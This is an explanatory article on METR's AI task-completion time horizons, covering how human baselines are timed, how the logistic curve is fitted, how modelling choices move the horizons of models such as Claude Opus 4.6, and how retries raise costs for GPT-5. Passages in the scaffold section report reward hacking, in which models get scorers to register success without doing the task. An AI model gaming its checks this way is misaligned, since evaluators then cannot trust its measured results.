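# How retries, scaffolds and human help change measured AI task horizons

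## What a task-completion time horizon measures

A task-completion time horizon measures an AI agent's ability by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. An agent here is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands, read files and keep working until it finishes a job. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do without supervision. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al.) introduced it in March 2025. In the paper's updated version, the horizon grows from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025), doubling about every seven months.

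Measuring tasks by how long they take people solves an old problem with benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems on which developers compare models. Models do poorly on a new benchmark at first but solve nearly all of it within a few years, and scores on it cannot be compared with scores on its harder successor. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that the project aimed for a single vertical axis on which models many years apart could appear together. Human time provides that axis and makes the result easy to grasp, which partly explains why forecasters and policymakers quote it so often. But a horizon depends on the test procedure, which sets how often the agent may try, what software surrounds it, how much text it may process and whether anybody helps.

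### Timing the people

METR starts with a collection of tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps lasting one to thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 came from HCAST, a set of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems that take people between a minute and thirty hours. The remaining seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that each take an expert about eight hours. One HCAST task, which takes a person 56 minutes, asks for a Python script that converts data from one format to another. The solver has to infer the conversion rules from example files.

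Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, are then timed as they attempt the tasks in the same computing environment the agents will use. METR pays them bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. The **task length** is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one slow worker. If three people need 20, 40 and 80 minutes, the geometric mean is 40 minutes, while the ordinary average is about 47. If there is no usable human time, a researcher or other expert estimates the task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's current suite rely on such estimates.

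METR discards failed human attempts, which shifts every horizon it calculates. Of 558 human attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 succeeded. Kwa and colleagues defend discarding the failures by arguing that people often gave up for reasons that do not apply to a machine, including a payment scheme that rewarded moving on. They acknowledge that it makes long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the failures and got horizons 28 to 47% longer, while the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

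Task length also depends on the choice of people to time, who know the field but have never seen the project. When METR gave some of its own software issues to contractors of this kind, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Task length is therefore the time a competent newcomer takes, and someone who has worked on a codebase for years may finish a "two-hour task" in less than half an hour.

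### Running the agent and fitting a curve

The agent attempts each task several times, starting fresh each time. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task; METR now makes six, according to its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The scoring program marks each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets the threshold for success at roughly human performance. For RE-Bench, that is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

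Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR summarises the fall with a logistic curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task length, p(t) is the predicted chance of success in one attempt, and h and β are estimated separately for each agent. When t equals h, the ratio t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how fast performance falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 2^β. Fitting finds the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Each task is weighted by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, which is a group of closely related tasks such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. Twenty tasks in one family therefore count as much as about four and a half unrelated ones.

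To get the horizon at some other success rate p, one turns the equation round. From 1/p = 1 + (t/h)^β it follows that (t/h)^β = 1/p − 1, and so

horizon at success rate p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

which is the form that METR (2026) gives in a March note on its modelling assumptions. At 80% the bracket is 1/4. With only two parameters, the 50% and 80% figures are two readings from one curve. METR (2026), in a January post by one of the paper's main authors on the limits of the measure, warns that better results on very hard tasks can even lower the 80% horizon, because the whole curve tilts. Other reasonable curves give somewhat different horizons from the same runs.

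Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians, define the time horizon without assuming a particular curve. They consider an agent's chance of completing a task in one attempt, when the task is drawn from all those in some population that take humans a given length of time. The horizon at success rate q is the length at which that chance equals q. This definition assumes that the chance of success falls steadily as tasks get longer. It also applies to a single run and a particular population of tasks, neither of which is clear from a figure in hours alone.

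The estimates are rough. METR calculates error bars by resampling task families, tasks and runs thousands of times and refitting the curve each time. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had an estimated 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

### GPT-5 as a worked example

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In a later report on its successor GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, and its 80% horizon at 26 minutes. These two figures fix the slope:

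26/137 = (1/4)^(1/β), so β = ln 4 / ln(137/26) ≈ 0.83

An 80% horizon of 25 minutes would make it 0.81, so nothing should hang on the second decimal.

GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, and its success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. With β at 0.83, the curve gives it an 86% chance of completing a task that takes a person fifteen minutes, 67% at one hour, 39% at four hours and 26% at eight. Extrapolating the curve gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but no evidence supports that number. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

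The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks that differ a good deal. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This variation among tasks of similar length is called **task heterogeneity**, and it limits how much retries can help.

GPT-5 illustrates the arithmetic but is far behind the present frontier. Its estimated 50% horizon has also changed, to 3 hours 34 minutes on the larger task suite that METR adopted in January 2026. By May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR has since extended its tests, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in their 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According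 to Faisal's (2026) news report on that update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

### Task length is not running time

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, not, as many readers assume, to how long the agent can work before it goes astray. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. If an agent did the 56-minute conversion task in ten minutes, it would still count as a 56-minute task in the horizon calculation.

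An agent can run for a long time on a task that isn't hard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Vending-Bench, a test whose runs exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) even though the individual decisions are simple. The same paper notes that repeated failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty. An agent that runs all night because it keeps failing may well have a short time horizon.

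A task's length, for a time horizon, is the length of the work that has to happen in sequence. If an agent solves a thousand separate mathematics problems that would each take a person an hour, it has replaced a thousand hours of labour, but METR would call this a one-hour task done a thousand times. The problems can be split among a thousand people, or a thousand copies of the agent, and no one needs to know what the others found. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

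The GPT-5 curve gives the agent a 67% chance of solving each problem, so it should solve about 670 in a batch of a thousand. Running more copies would finish the batch sooner without changing that share. The same curve gives about a 0.6% chance of completing a single thousand-hour task, but that figure is an extrapolation far beyond any task METR has timed.

A horizon also depends on the domain. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a screen than for software. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and cautions that each model's 50% horizon there is sensitive to the choice of human times. The paper uses a "fastest-five" baseline, which is a stricter standard than the times of METR's contractors.

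### The conditions of an attempt

To define the remaining terms, suppose GPT-5 has a 68% chance of completing the 56-minute conversion task, which is the chance its curve gives for tasks of that length.

An **attempt**, or run, begins with a clean copy of the task and ends when the agent succeeds, fails or reaches a limit. If the agent writes a script, sees an error message and corrects the script, all of that is one attempt. In a second attempt, the agent starts with no memory of the first. The **verifier** is the test, program or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. In this example, it might be a program that runs the finished script on files the agent has not seen.

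Now give the agent three attempts. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is **pass@k**, and the chance that all of them do is **pass^k**. For independent attempts with the same success probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

so pass@3 is 97% and pass^3 is 31%, on either side of the 68% for a single try. Which one matters depends on the use. Someone who can check the output cheaply and needs one good script cares about the first, and a firm that runs the agent unattended every night cares about the second. METR's six or eight runs are there to estimate p itself. They do not give the agent eight chances to pass. And the formulas hold task by task: for a task the agent can never do, pass@k is zero however large k becomes.

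In **best-of-n**, the agent makes n attempts at a task and a selector submits the one it prefers. A perfect selector achieves pass@n, while one that picks at random achieves the single-attempt success rate, p. Kwa and colleagues note that such methods can substantially improve results on some of their tasks, and that there was room in the budget for them, since more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged.

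The **scaffold** is the software around the model: its tools, its prompts and the loop in which it acts. METR ran most of the early models in a simple scaffold called Modular. The model proposes a command, and the scaffold executes it and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its limit. METR used a different scaffold, Triframe, for OpenAI's o1, which handled tools badly in the simple loop. At every step, Triframe has the model draft a plan, propose three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, and score all six twice. It then executes the command with the best average score. What METR counts as one attempt can therefore include proposing and choosing among many commands.

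A **token budget** caps the text an agent may process before the scaffold stops it. If the budget runs out while the agent is still testing its script, METR records a failure, although the agent might have succeeded with more tokens. Statisticians call this kind of cutoff **censoring**. METR tries to set budgets high enough not to affect results, but the level required changes over time. Sato, a co-author of the 2025 paper, said in an online comment that METR had originally chosen a limit of two million tokens as "high enough to not be a bottleneck", but that this choice was possibly out of date. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens, partly because the scaffold used more tokens per action with that model, and saw only modest gains beyond five million.

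**Human intervention** is any hint, correction, choice or repair that a person supplies during an attempt. For example, a colleague who points out that the dates in a half-finished script are in the American order has intervened, and may well have kept the attempt from failing. None of METR's tasks involves a back-and-forth with a person, so METR's January post leaves open whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with the feedback a manager would normally give.

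A published horizon is measured with each of these conditions fixed at one setting. METR's figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2 hours 42 minutes, describes that model in METR's own scaffold, with 32 million tokens, one attempt at a time and no help. The figure also depends on how METR scores reward hacking, in which a model gets the scoring program to register a success without doing the task as intended. METR re-scores clear cases as failures, and counting them as successes would have raised the figure to 3 hours 50 minutes. This choice made a much larger difference for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports 11.3 hours with reward hacking counted as failure and over 270 hours with it counted as success, though the second figure is well outside the range METR trusts.

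METR also calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical composite agent, which gets the best result that any agent achieved on each task, selected after the fact. Its horizon was about 10 hours. METR thinks luck heavily inflated this figure, possibly along with some reward hacking, and does not believe that anyone could build an agent that comes close to it with one attempt per task.

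## The METR software tasks: how the choice of curve moves the horizon

METR has to choose a statistical model to turn an agent's recorded runs into a horizon, and for the strongest agents the choice matters a good deal. In March 2026 METR published a reanalysis of its own data by the statistician Alexander Barry, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The main example is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon METR had measured up to then. METR's standard curve gives it a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, while other defensible treatments of the same data give about 5 to 12 hours.

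### The tasks and the fit

The runs come from Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR adopted in January 2026. It has 228 tasks in 79 families: 66 single-step tasks, 157 from HCAST and 5 from RE-Bench. As before, none takes a person more than 30 hours. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons had mostly taken people eight hours or less, which was too short for the models coming out at the time.

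For each agent, the fitting software looks for the horizon h and the slope β that maximise a weighted log-likelihood:

Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

The sum runs over tasks. S is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at the task, p is the chance of success the curve predicts for a task of that length, and w is a weight that keeps large task families from dominating the sum. Each term is highest when p equals S.

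The formula treats repeated runs at a task as independent, but they are not. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent, an agent would get the same result on every run for about 60% of its tasks, but the actual figure is 83%. Agents mostly either can do a task or can't, so eight runs at one task give much less information than single runs at eight tasks.

METR's error bars allow for this by using a three-level bootstrap. It draws 79 families at random from the 79 in the suite, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then resamples the tasks within each family and the runs within each task in the same way. After each full resample, the software recalculates the weights and refits the curve. The confidence interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. AIgazine reported that METR's first published estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5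 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. The upper end is more than three times the length of the longest task in the suite.

This kind of interval shows how much the estimated horizon depends on which tasks were in the suite. METR considers that the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. But every refit uses the same type of curve and treats the human times as exact, so the interval leaves out any error from those two assumptions.

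### How failures on easy tasks lengthen the horizon

Language models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and the logistic curve fits these failures poorly. Its predicted success rate quickly approaches 100% as tasks get very short, and the log-likelihood drops sharply when a near-certain prediction is wrong. Suppose the curve gives an agent a 99.9% chance of success at a one-minute task and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. The task then contributes 0.9 ln 0.999 + 0.1 ln 0.001, or about −0.69, to the log-likelihood, about the same as if the curve had predicted 50%.

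The software can avoid the penalty only by making the curve flatter, so that it predicts some failures on short tasks. Because the curve has only two parameters, flattening it at the short end flattens it everywhere. It then falls below 80% at a shorter task length and reaches 50% at a longer one. Failures on very long tasks would limit how far the 50% point could move, but the suite has no tasks above 30 hours and few near that length.

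METR demonstrated the effect by counting every run of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success and fitting the curve again. This only added successes, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to a little over two hours.

The slopes explain this odd result. METR's figures imply that the original 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which makes β roughly 0.6. On that curve the model has a 2% chance of failing a one-minute task. Removing the short failures raises β to about 0.95 and lowers that chance to about 0.25%. The two curves cross at a task length of between five and six hours, where both give the model about a 60% chance of success. The steeper curve is higher for shorter tasks and lower for longer ones, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The 12-hour figure therefore depends partly on failures on tasks that take a person a few minutes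 or less. Among the models METR tested, only Opus 4.6 lost much of its 50% horizon in this experiment, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

A mistake in METR's software exaggerated the same effect until 3 March 2026. The software maximised ten times the log-likelihood minus the square of the slope, instead of the log-likelihood alone. Statisticians use such a penalty, called regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise. Here it pulled every slope towards zero, which made the curves too flat. The resulting 50% horizons were too long for strong models and mostly too short for weak models, whose 50% point lies among the shortest tasks. The 80% horizons were generally too short. Correcting the mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and it accounts for the fall in Opus 4.6's estimate from about 14.5 hours to 12.

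### Other curves

METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting a curve to the same results. One multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has a 0.5% chance of failure, loosely based on how often people make mistakes on trivial tasks. Another replaces the logistic function with a Cauchy curve, which approaches certainty far more slowly. Others minimise squared error, which penalises confident mistakes much less than the log-likelihood does. METR also tried a Weibull curve from survival analysis and several methods that assume no particular shape and smooth the success rates of tasks of similar length.

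For recent models, reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. For Opus 4.6, the highest estimate was about 1.5 times the lowest at 50% and about twice the lowest at 80%. Older models' horizons changed less because the task set has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than their 50% horizons. Nearly all the alternative estimates fell within METR's published intervals, but those intervals are so wide that this is a weak test.

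The most important of these alternatives keeps the logistic curve but gives all models the same slope, so only the horizon differs between them. With this shared slope, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes, both calculated from percentages in METR's note.

### Which tasks count, and how long they are

About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks, so a developer could have trained a model on those tasks, deliberately or not. METR checked for this by recalculating the horizons from the private tasks alone. Most models' 50% horizons moved up or down by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

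Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, the previous model, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised them. RE-Bench tasks involve making something faster or better, as measured by a numerical score, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at that kind of work in general. METR thinks the scores are genuine and sees them as an example of how much a few tasks can change a result. There is reason to prefer the lower number when estimating how the model would do at other kinds of eight-hour jobs.

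The human times are another weak point. METR compared people who had completed the same task and found that 80% of individual times fell within a factor of about three of the task's true length. The factor was about four for tasks whose length an expert had estimated. The longest tasks rely heavily on estimates. In an online discussion of Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Barry said that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had a human time.

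Errors of this size bias the measured horizon. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be too high, just as the top scorers in an exam tend to have been lucky. If a job listed at sixteen hours really takes eight, an agent that completes it gets too much credit. Noise also mixes easy and hard tasks at every recorded length, which flattens the curve and lowers the 80% horizon.

METR tried two corrections. The simpler one, capping every task at eight hours, shortened recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. The other, SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), adds increasing amounts of extra random noise to the human times, records how the horizon changes, and projects the trend back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6 on the standard curve, SIMEX gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%. METR warns against relying on that number. When it added about as much noise as the data already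 contained, the effect on the horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase.

| Treatment of Claude Opus 4.6's results | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curve | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h | just over 2 h |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
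| Standard curve, corrected for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The noise correction hardly changes the shared-slope result, which ends up at 7 hours 51 minutes, close to the corrected figure for the standard curve. The two methods differed by more than three and a half hours before the correction, so their near agreement is some reason to think that eight hours describes Opus 4.6 on this suite better than twelve. It is not a strong reason, because METR's discarding of failed human attempts biases the estimate in the opposite direction, and none of these corrections accounts for that.

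### What an 80% horizon adds

METR compared the curves by how well they predicted results left out of the fit. In this leave-one-family-out test, for every model and every task family, it removed all of the model's attempts at that family, fitted each curve to the model's remaining results and predicted how the model would do on the missing family. Leaving out single tasks would have made prediction too easy, because the curves would have been fitted to similar tasks from the same family.

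The curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best, by both squared error and likelihood. METR had arrived at it by pulling each model's slope more and more strongly towards the average, and predictions kept improving until all the slopes were the same. Most of the other curves, including the original logistic, predicted about as well as each other, so the test gives little basis for choosing among them.

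Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the result on 228 tasks and 26 models. They scored predictions in twelve ways, and the shared slope beat METR's standard method on eleven. They then improved on the shared slope by dropping the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for an AI. Instead, they fitted one flexible curve, common to all models, that converts human time into difficulty. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for a model than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch substantially changes the horizons of models from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new fits are nearly the same, so the new curve does not settle the uncertainty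 about Opus 4.6.

The success of the shared slope suggests that the 80% horizon adds little information to the 50% horizon. As Zhao (2026) notes in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, the slope of a logistic curve alone determines the ratio between the two horizons. If all models have the same slope, we can calculate any model's 80% horizon by dividing its 50% horizon by the same number, about 5.2 according to METR's figures. GPT-5's two original figures, 137 and 26 minutes, have almost exactly this ratio.

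On METR's data, differences between models in the gap between their 50% and 80% horizons are mostly noise, and using them makes predictions worse. People often read this gap as a measure of reliability. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of four hours would look more reliable than one with horizons of ten hours and one hour. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. This similarity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the two horizons would grow at the same rate if every model's curve had the same slope.

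None of this proves that all models are equally reliable. METR has 228 tasks, ranging from a second to 30 hours, which may be too few to tell one slope from another. The suite could easily miss that a model almost never fails easy tasks, though such reliability would be valuable to anyone running the model unattended. In his January post, METR's Thomas Kwa described the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought" and recommended more flexible curves to anyone with a large enough benchmark.

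Jonas Moss's reanalysis shows that the data only loosely determine the 80% horizon. His statistical model gives each task its own difficulty, which may be well above or below what its length suggests. He then distinguishes two 80% horizons. The typical horizon is the length at which the AI has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a task picked at random, which may be unusually hard. The two horizons are equal at 50% success but differ by about a factor of ten or more at 80%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Moss gets a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes, while METR had reported about 15 minutes.

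Moss first argued that METR was reporting the typical figure and so overstated what models could do. Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, including the hard ones, so its figure is closer to the marginal one. Moss accepted that he had misdescribed METR's method. Barry had meanwhile built a similar model, and its 80% horizons for the leading AI models were about twice METR's. He suspected that Moss's were so low because Moss's model treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Competent statisticians working from much the same runs therefore disagree about the 80% horizon by more than a factor of ten, though their 50% horizons are much closer.

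### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

Many jobs need far more than 80% reliability. Kwa suggests that some are not worth automating below 98%, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. A horizon can be calculated for any success rate, but at 99% the result depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. For Opus 4.6, the standard curve gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, while the curve with a shared slope gives about two minutes. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 6, compared with 1.4 at 50%.

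Even with the 300 tasks per length that METR thinks necessary, a model with a true success rate of 99% would fail only about three. The tasks would also have to be very short, and METR says that short tasks are harder to design and harder to time people on reliably. If errors made 2% of the tasks in a suite impossible, even a flawless agent would score 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

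METR expects the true horizon at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That may be right, but the similar rates are weak evidence for it because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve.

### Too few tasks near the frontier

The best-known criticism of the method is *How to game the METR plot*, published in December 2025 by a researcher who writes as shash42. The researcher pointed out that the leading models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, and that only 14 of the original tasks were of that length. Solving one or two more of them would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public, and many of the tasks in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. A developer could train a model on similar problems and raise its measured horizon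 without making it better at long tasks in general. The developer might do this unintentionally, since these are skills that developers want anyway.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the post's main example. It succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. There were only six tasks between two and four hours, mostly cybersecurity contests, but the model failed all of them, which lowered the whole curve and therefore the horizon.

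shash42 also suspected that the exponential trend was a product of the logistic curve, because average accuracy and an assumed slope of 0.7 were enough to reproduce it. A METR employee, speaking personally, answered by fitting a cruder function to the same results and getting an exponential trend again. Another commenter dropped the curve altogether and used only tasks close to each candidate length, which widened the intervals but left the trend much the same. shash42 conceded that the logistic fit probably did not matter. The METR employee gave a different explanation: the task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and models' raw scores have risen at a roughly constant rate. The exponential growth therefore does depend on measuring difficulty by the logarithm of human time, a choice that the critics and METR's defenders had both taken over from the original paper.

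METR acknowledged the shortage of tasks. One of the original paper's authors replied that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of his list of problems. The January post says the size of the suite "was originally fine but is now becoming a problem", particularly above two hours. Time Horizon 1.1 was the first remedy, but by the end of February METR described the new suite as nearly saturated. The technology news site The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, which is why METR gave no precise figure for Claude Mythos Preview in May. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the tasks Kinniment and colleagues added in November are far longer than those in the original suite.

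All this affects long-range forecasts less than it affects comparisons between models. An unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the horizons together, so the rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculated how each kind of error would change the forecast date for models reaching a one-month horizon. The date is 0.6 years later if the measured horizons are all twice as long as they should be, and 4.8 years later if horizons double half as fast as they seem to.

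The shape of the trend is less certain than its recent speed. Moss fitted four growth patterns to the data, including a steady exponential and one that keeps accelerating, and all four matched the past equally well. Models reach a one-month 50% horizon around September 2028 if growth is steadily exponential, or around November 2027 if it keeps accelerating.

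## Repeated attempts: GPT-5 and the SWE-bench Verified runs

METR's horizons describe an agent that gets one attempt at each task. In practice, a user can rerun an agent that fails, and this takes no human effort if a program checks the work. If the agent failed through bad luck, a few more tries could turn a two-hour horizon into one of more than a day. Retries don't help with tasks that are beyond the agent's ability, and these account for most of GPT-5's failures.

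### What independent attempts would achieve

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of completing every task of a given length, and no attempt affects another. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Otherwise at least one succeeds, which is why

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

By the same reasoning, all k succeed with probability pass^k = p^k.

The 50% horizon for k attempts is the task length at which pass@k equals one half. With six attempts, the agent needs only a 10.9% chance on each. Putting this into the logistic curve gives

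horizon with k attempts = h / (2^(1/k) − 1)^(1/β)

For GPT-5, with h at 137 minutes and β at 0.83, the horizon grows by a factor of about 12.5, from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 28 hours, if only one of six attempts must succeed. If all six must succeed, each needs an 89.1% chance, and the horizon shrinks by the same factor, to 11 minutes. The factor is large because GPT-5's success rate falls slowly with task length. On tasks twelve times as long as its horizon, it still has a one-in-nine chance of succeeding on a single attempt.

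### Tasks that GPT-5 always or never completes

A 50% success rate can also mean that the agent always completes half the tasks and never completes the other half. Every attempt at a given task then has the same result, so pass@6 and pass^6 are both 50%, and retries don't change the horizon.

Most agents are somewhere between these extremes. If the chance of success P varies from task to task, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − P)^k over the tasks, and pass^k is the average of P^k. With two attempts and an average chance m, these come to

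pass@2 = 1 − (1 − m)² − Var(P) and pass^2 = m² + Var(P)

where Var(P) is the variance of the chances between tasks. Task heterogeneity therefore makes a second attempt less useful, and it makes a first success a better sign that the agent will succeed again.

Tasks near GPT-5's horizon vary widely in difficulty for the model. It always completes about a third of them, never completes another third, and sometimes completes the rest. In METR's usual six runs, it would therefore succeed at least once on about 67% of the tasks and all six times on about 33%. If the tasks were equally difficult, each with a 50% chance of success per run, those figures would be 98% and 1.6%.

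"Never" here means never in a handful of runs. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task fails six times in a row 53% of the time, and one with a 39% chance does so about 5% of the time. Some of the tasks in the failed third may therefore be solved on a seventh or a twentieth attempt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves 27% of a set of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark on an average try. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculates that it would solve 96% of them within ten tries if they were equally hard. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of them. Yet over thousands of tries it gets at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems. Repeated attempts probably help more on a mathematics problem with a short answer than on a software project with many parts that all have to work.

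Other failures persist across repeated attempts. In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues asked models to write simple comments in ten Python files from METR's own codebase. The task took the maintainers less than five minutes, but the models failed in all 30 runs. If every run had the same chance of success, that chance is unlikely to be above 10%.

A model may also fail a task because the verifier rejects correct work, in which case retrying won't help. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit of a suite of coding tasks that found 28 defects in the verifiers. Twenty-four of them made the verifier reject correct work, and in 27 of the 28 cases the auditors had first blamed the model.

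### What each extra attempt costs

In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) measures what retries add and what they cost, again with GPT-5 but this time on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems reported by users of open-source Python software. The agent has to change the code so that the project's automated tests pass. Under Huang's policy, the operator restores the original files and prompt after a failure and starts again, without telling the agent anything about what went wrong. The operator stops at the first success or at a fixed maximum number of attempts.

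Huang used existing runs of GPT-5 and did not run any agents. Researchers studying the cost of coding agents had run the model four times on every task, using a scaffold called OpenHands, and had released the results and the price of each run. Huang replayed these runs in every possible order. For a task with three runs, A, B and C, and a maximum of two attempts, there would be six ordered pairs, and the price of the second run would be included only where the first had failed. Huang averaged the results over all the orders and then over the tasks.

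| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Spending per task | Cost per completed task | Cost of each added completion | Success rate of the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.42 | $0.70 | $0.70 | 60% |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.61 | $0.92 | $3.02 | 16% |
| 3 | 68.5% | $0.77 | $1.13 | $6.96 | 7% |
| 4 | 70.0% | $0.93 | $1.32 | $10.14 | 5% |

The last column is calculated from the completion rates. After one attempt, 40.3% of the tasks remain incomplete. The second attempt completes another 6.4% of the total, or about 16% of those remaining tasks. If every task were equally hard, each attempt would succeed 60% of the time and four attempts would complete 97% of the tasks.

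Huang proves that the success rate has to fall in this way if tasks differ in difficulty. Let μ be the average chance of success among the tasks still unsolved before some attempt, and Var the variance of those chances. A task with chance P remains unsolved after the attempt with probability 1 − P, so easy tasks mostly leave the pool and hard ones mostly stay. The new average is

average of P(1 − P) / average of (1 − P) = (μ − μ² − Var) / (1 − μ) = μ − Var / (1 − μ)

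Since a variance cannot be negative, the average can only fall or stay the same, and it stays the same only if the remaining tasks are equally hard. The agent is as good on its fourth attempt as on its first, but it faces harder tasks. (The same selection can produce a falling hazard rate in survival models.)

If every attempt costs c, one more completion costs c/μ on average, so the cost rises as μ falls. In Huang's example, the agent has a 90% chance of completing each task in half the batch and a 10% chance for each of the rest. One attempt per task completes 50% of the batch, at a cost of 2c per completion. Nine tenths of the failures are hard tasks, so retrying the failures once raises completion only to 59% and raises the cost per completion to about 2.5c. If the agent had a 50% chance at every task, the retry would raise completion to 75% and leave the cost per completion at 2c.

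Hard tasks were also more expensive for GPT-5 to attempt. Allowing four attempts raised the cost per completed task by 90%. If every attempt had cost the same, the increase would have been about 75%.

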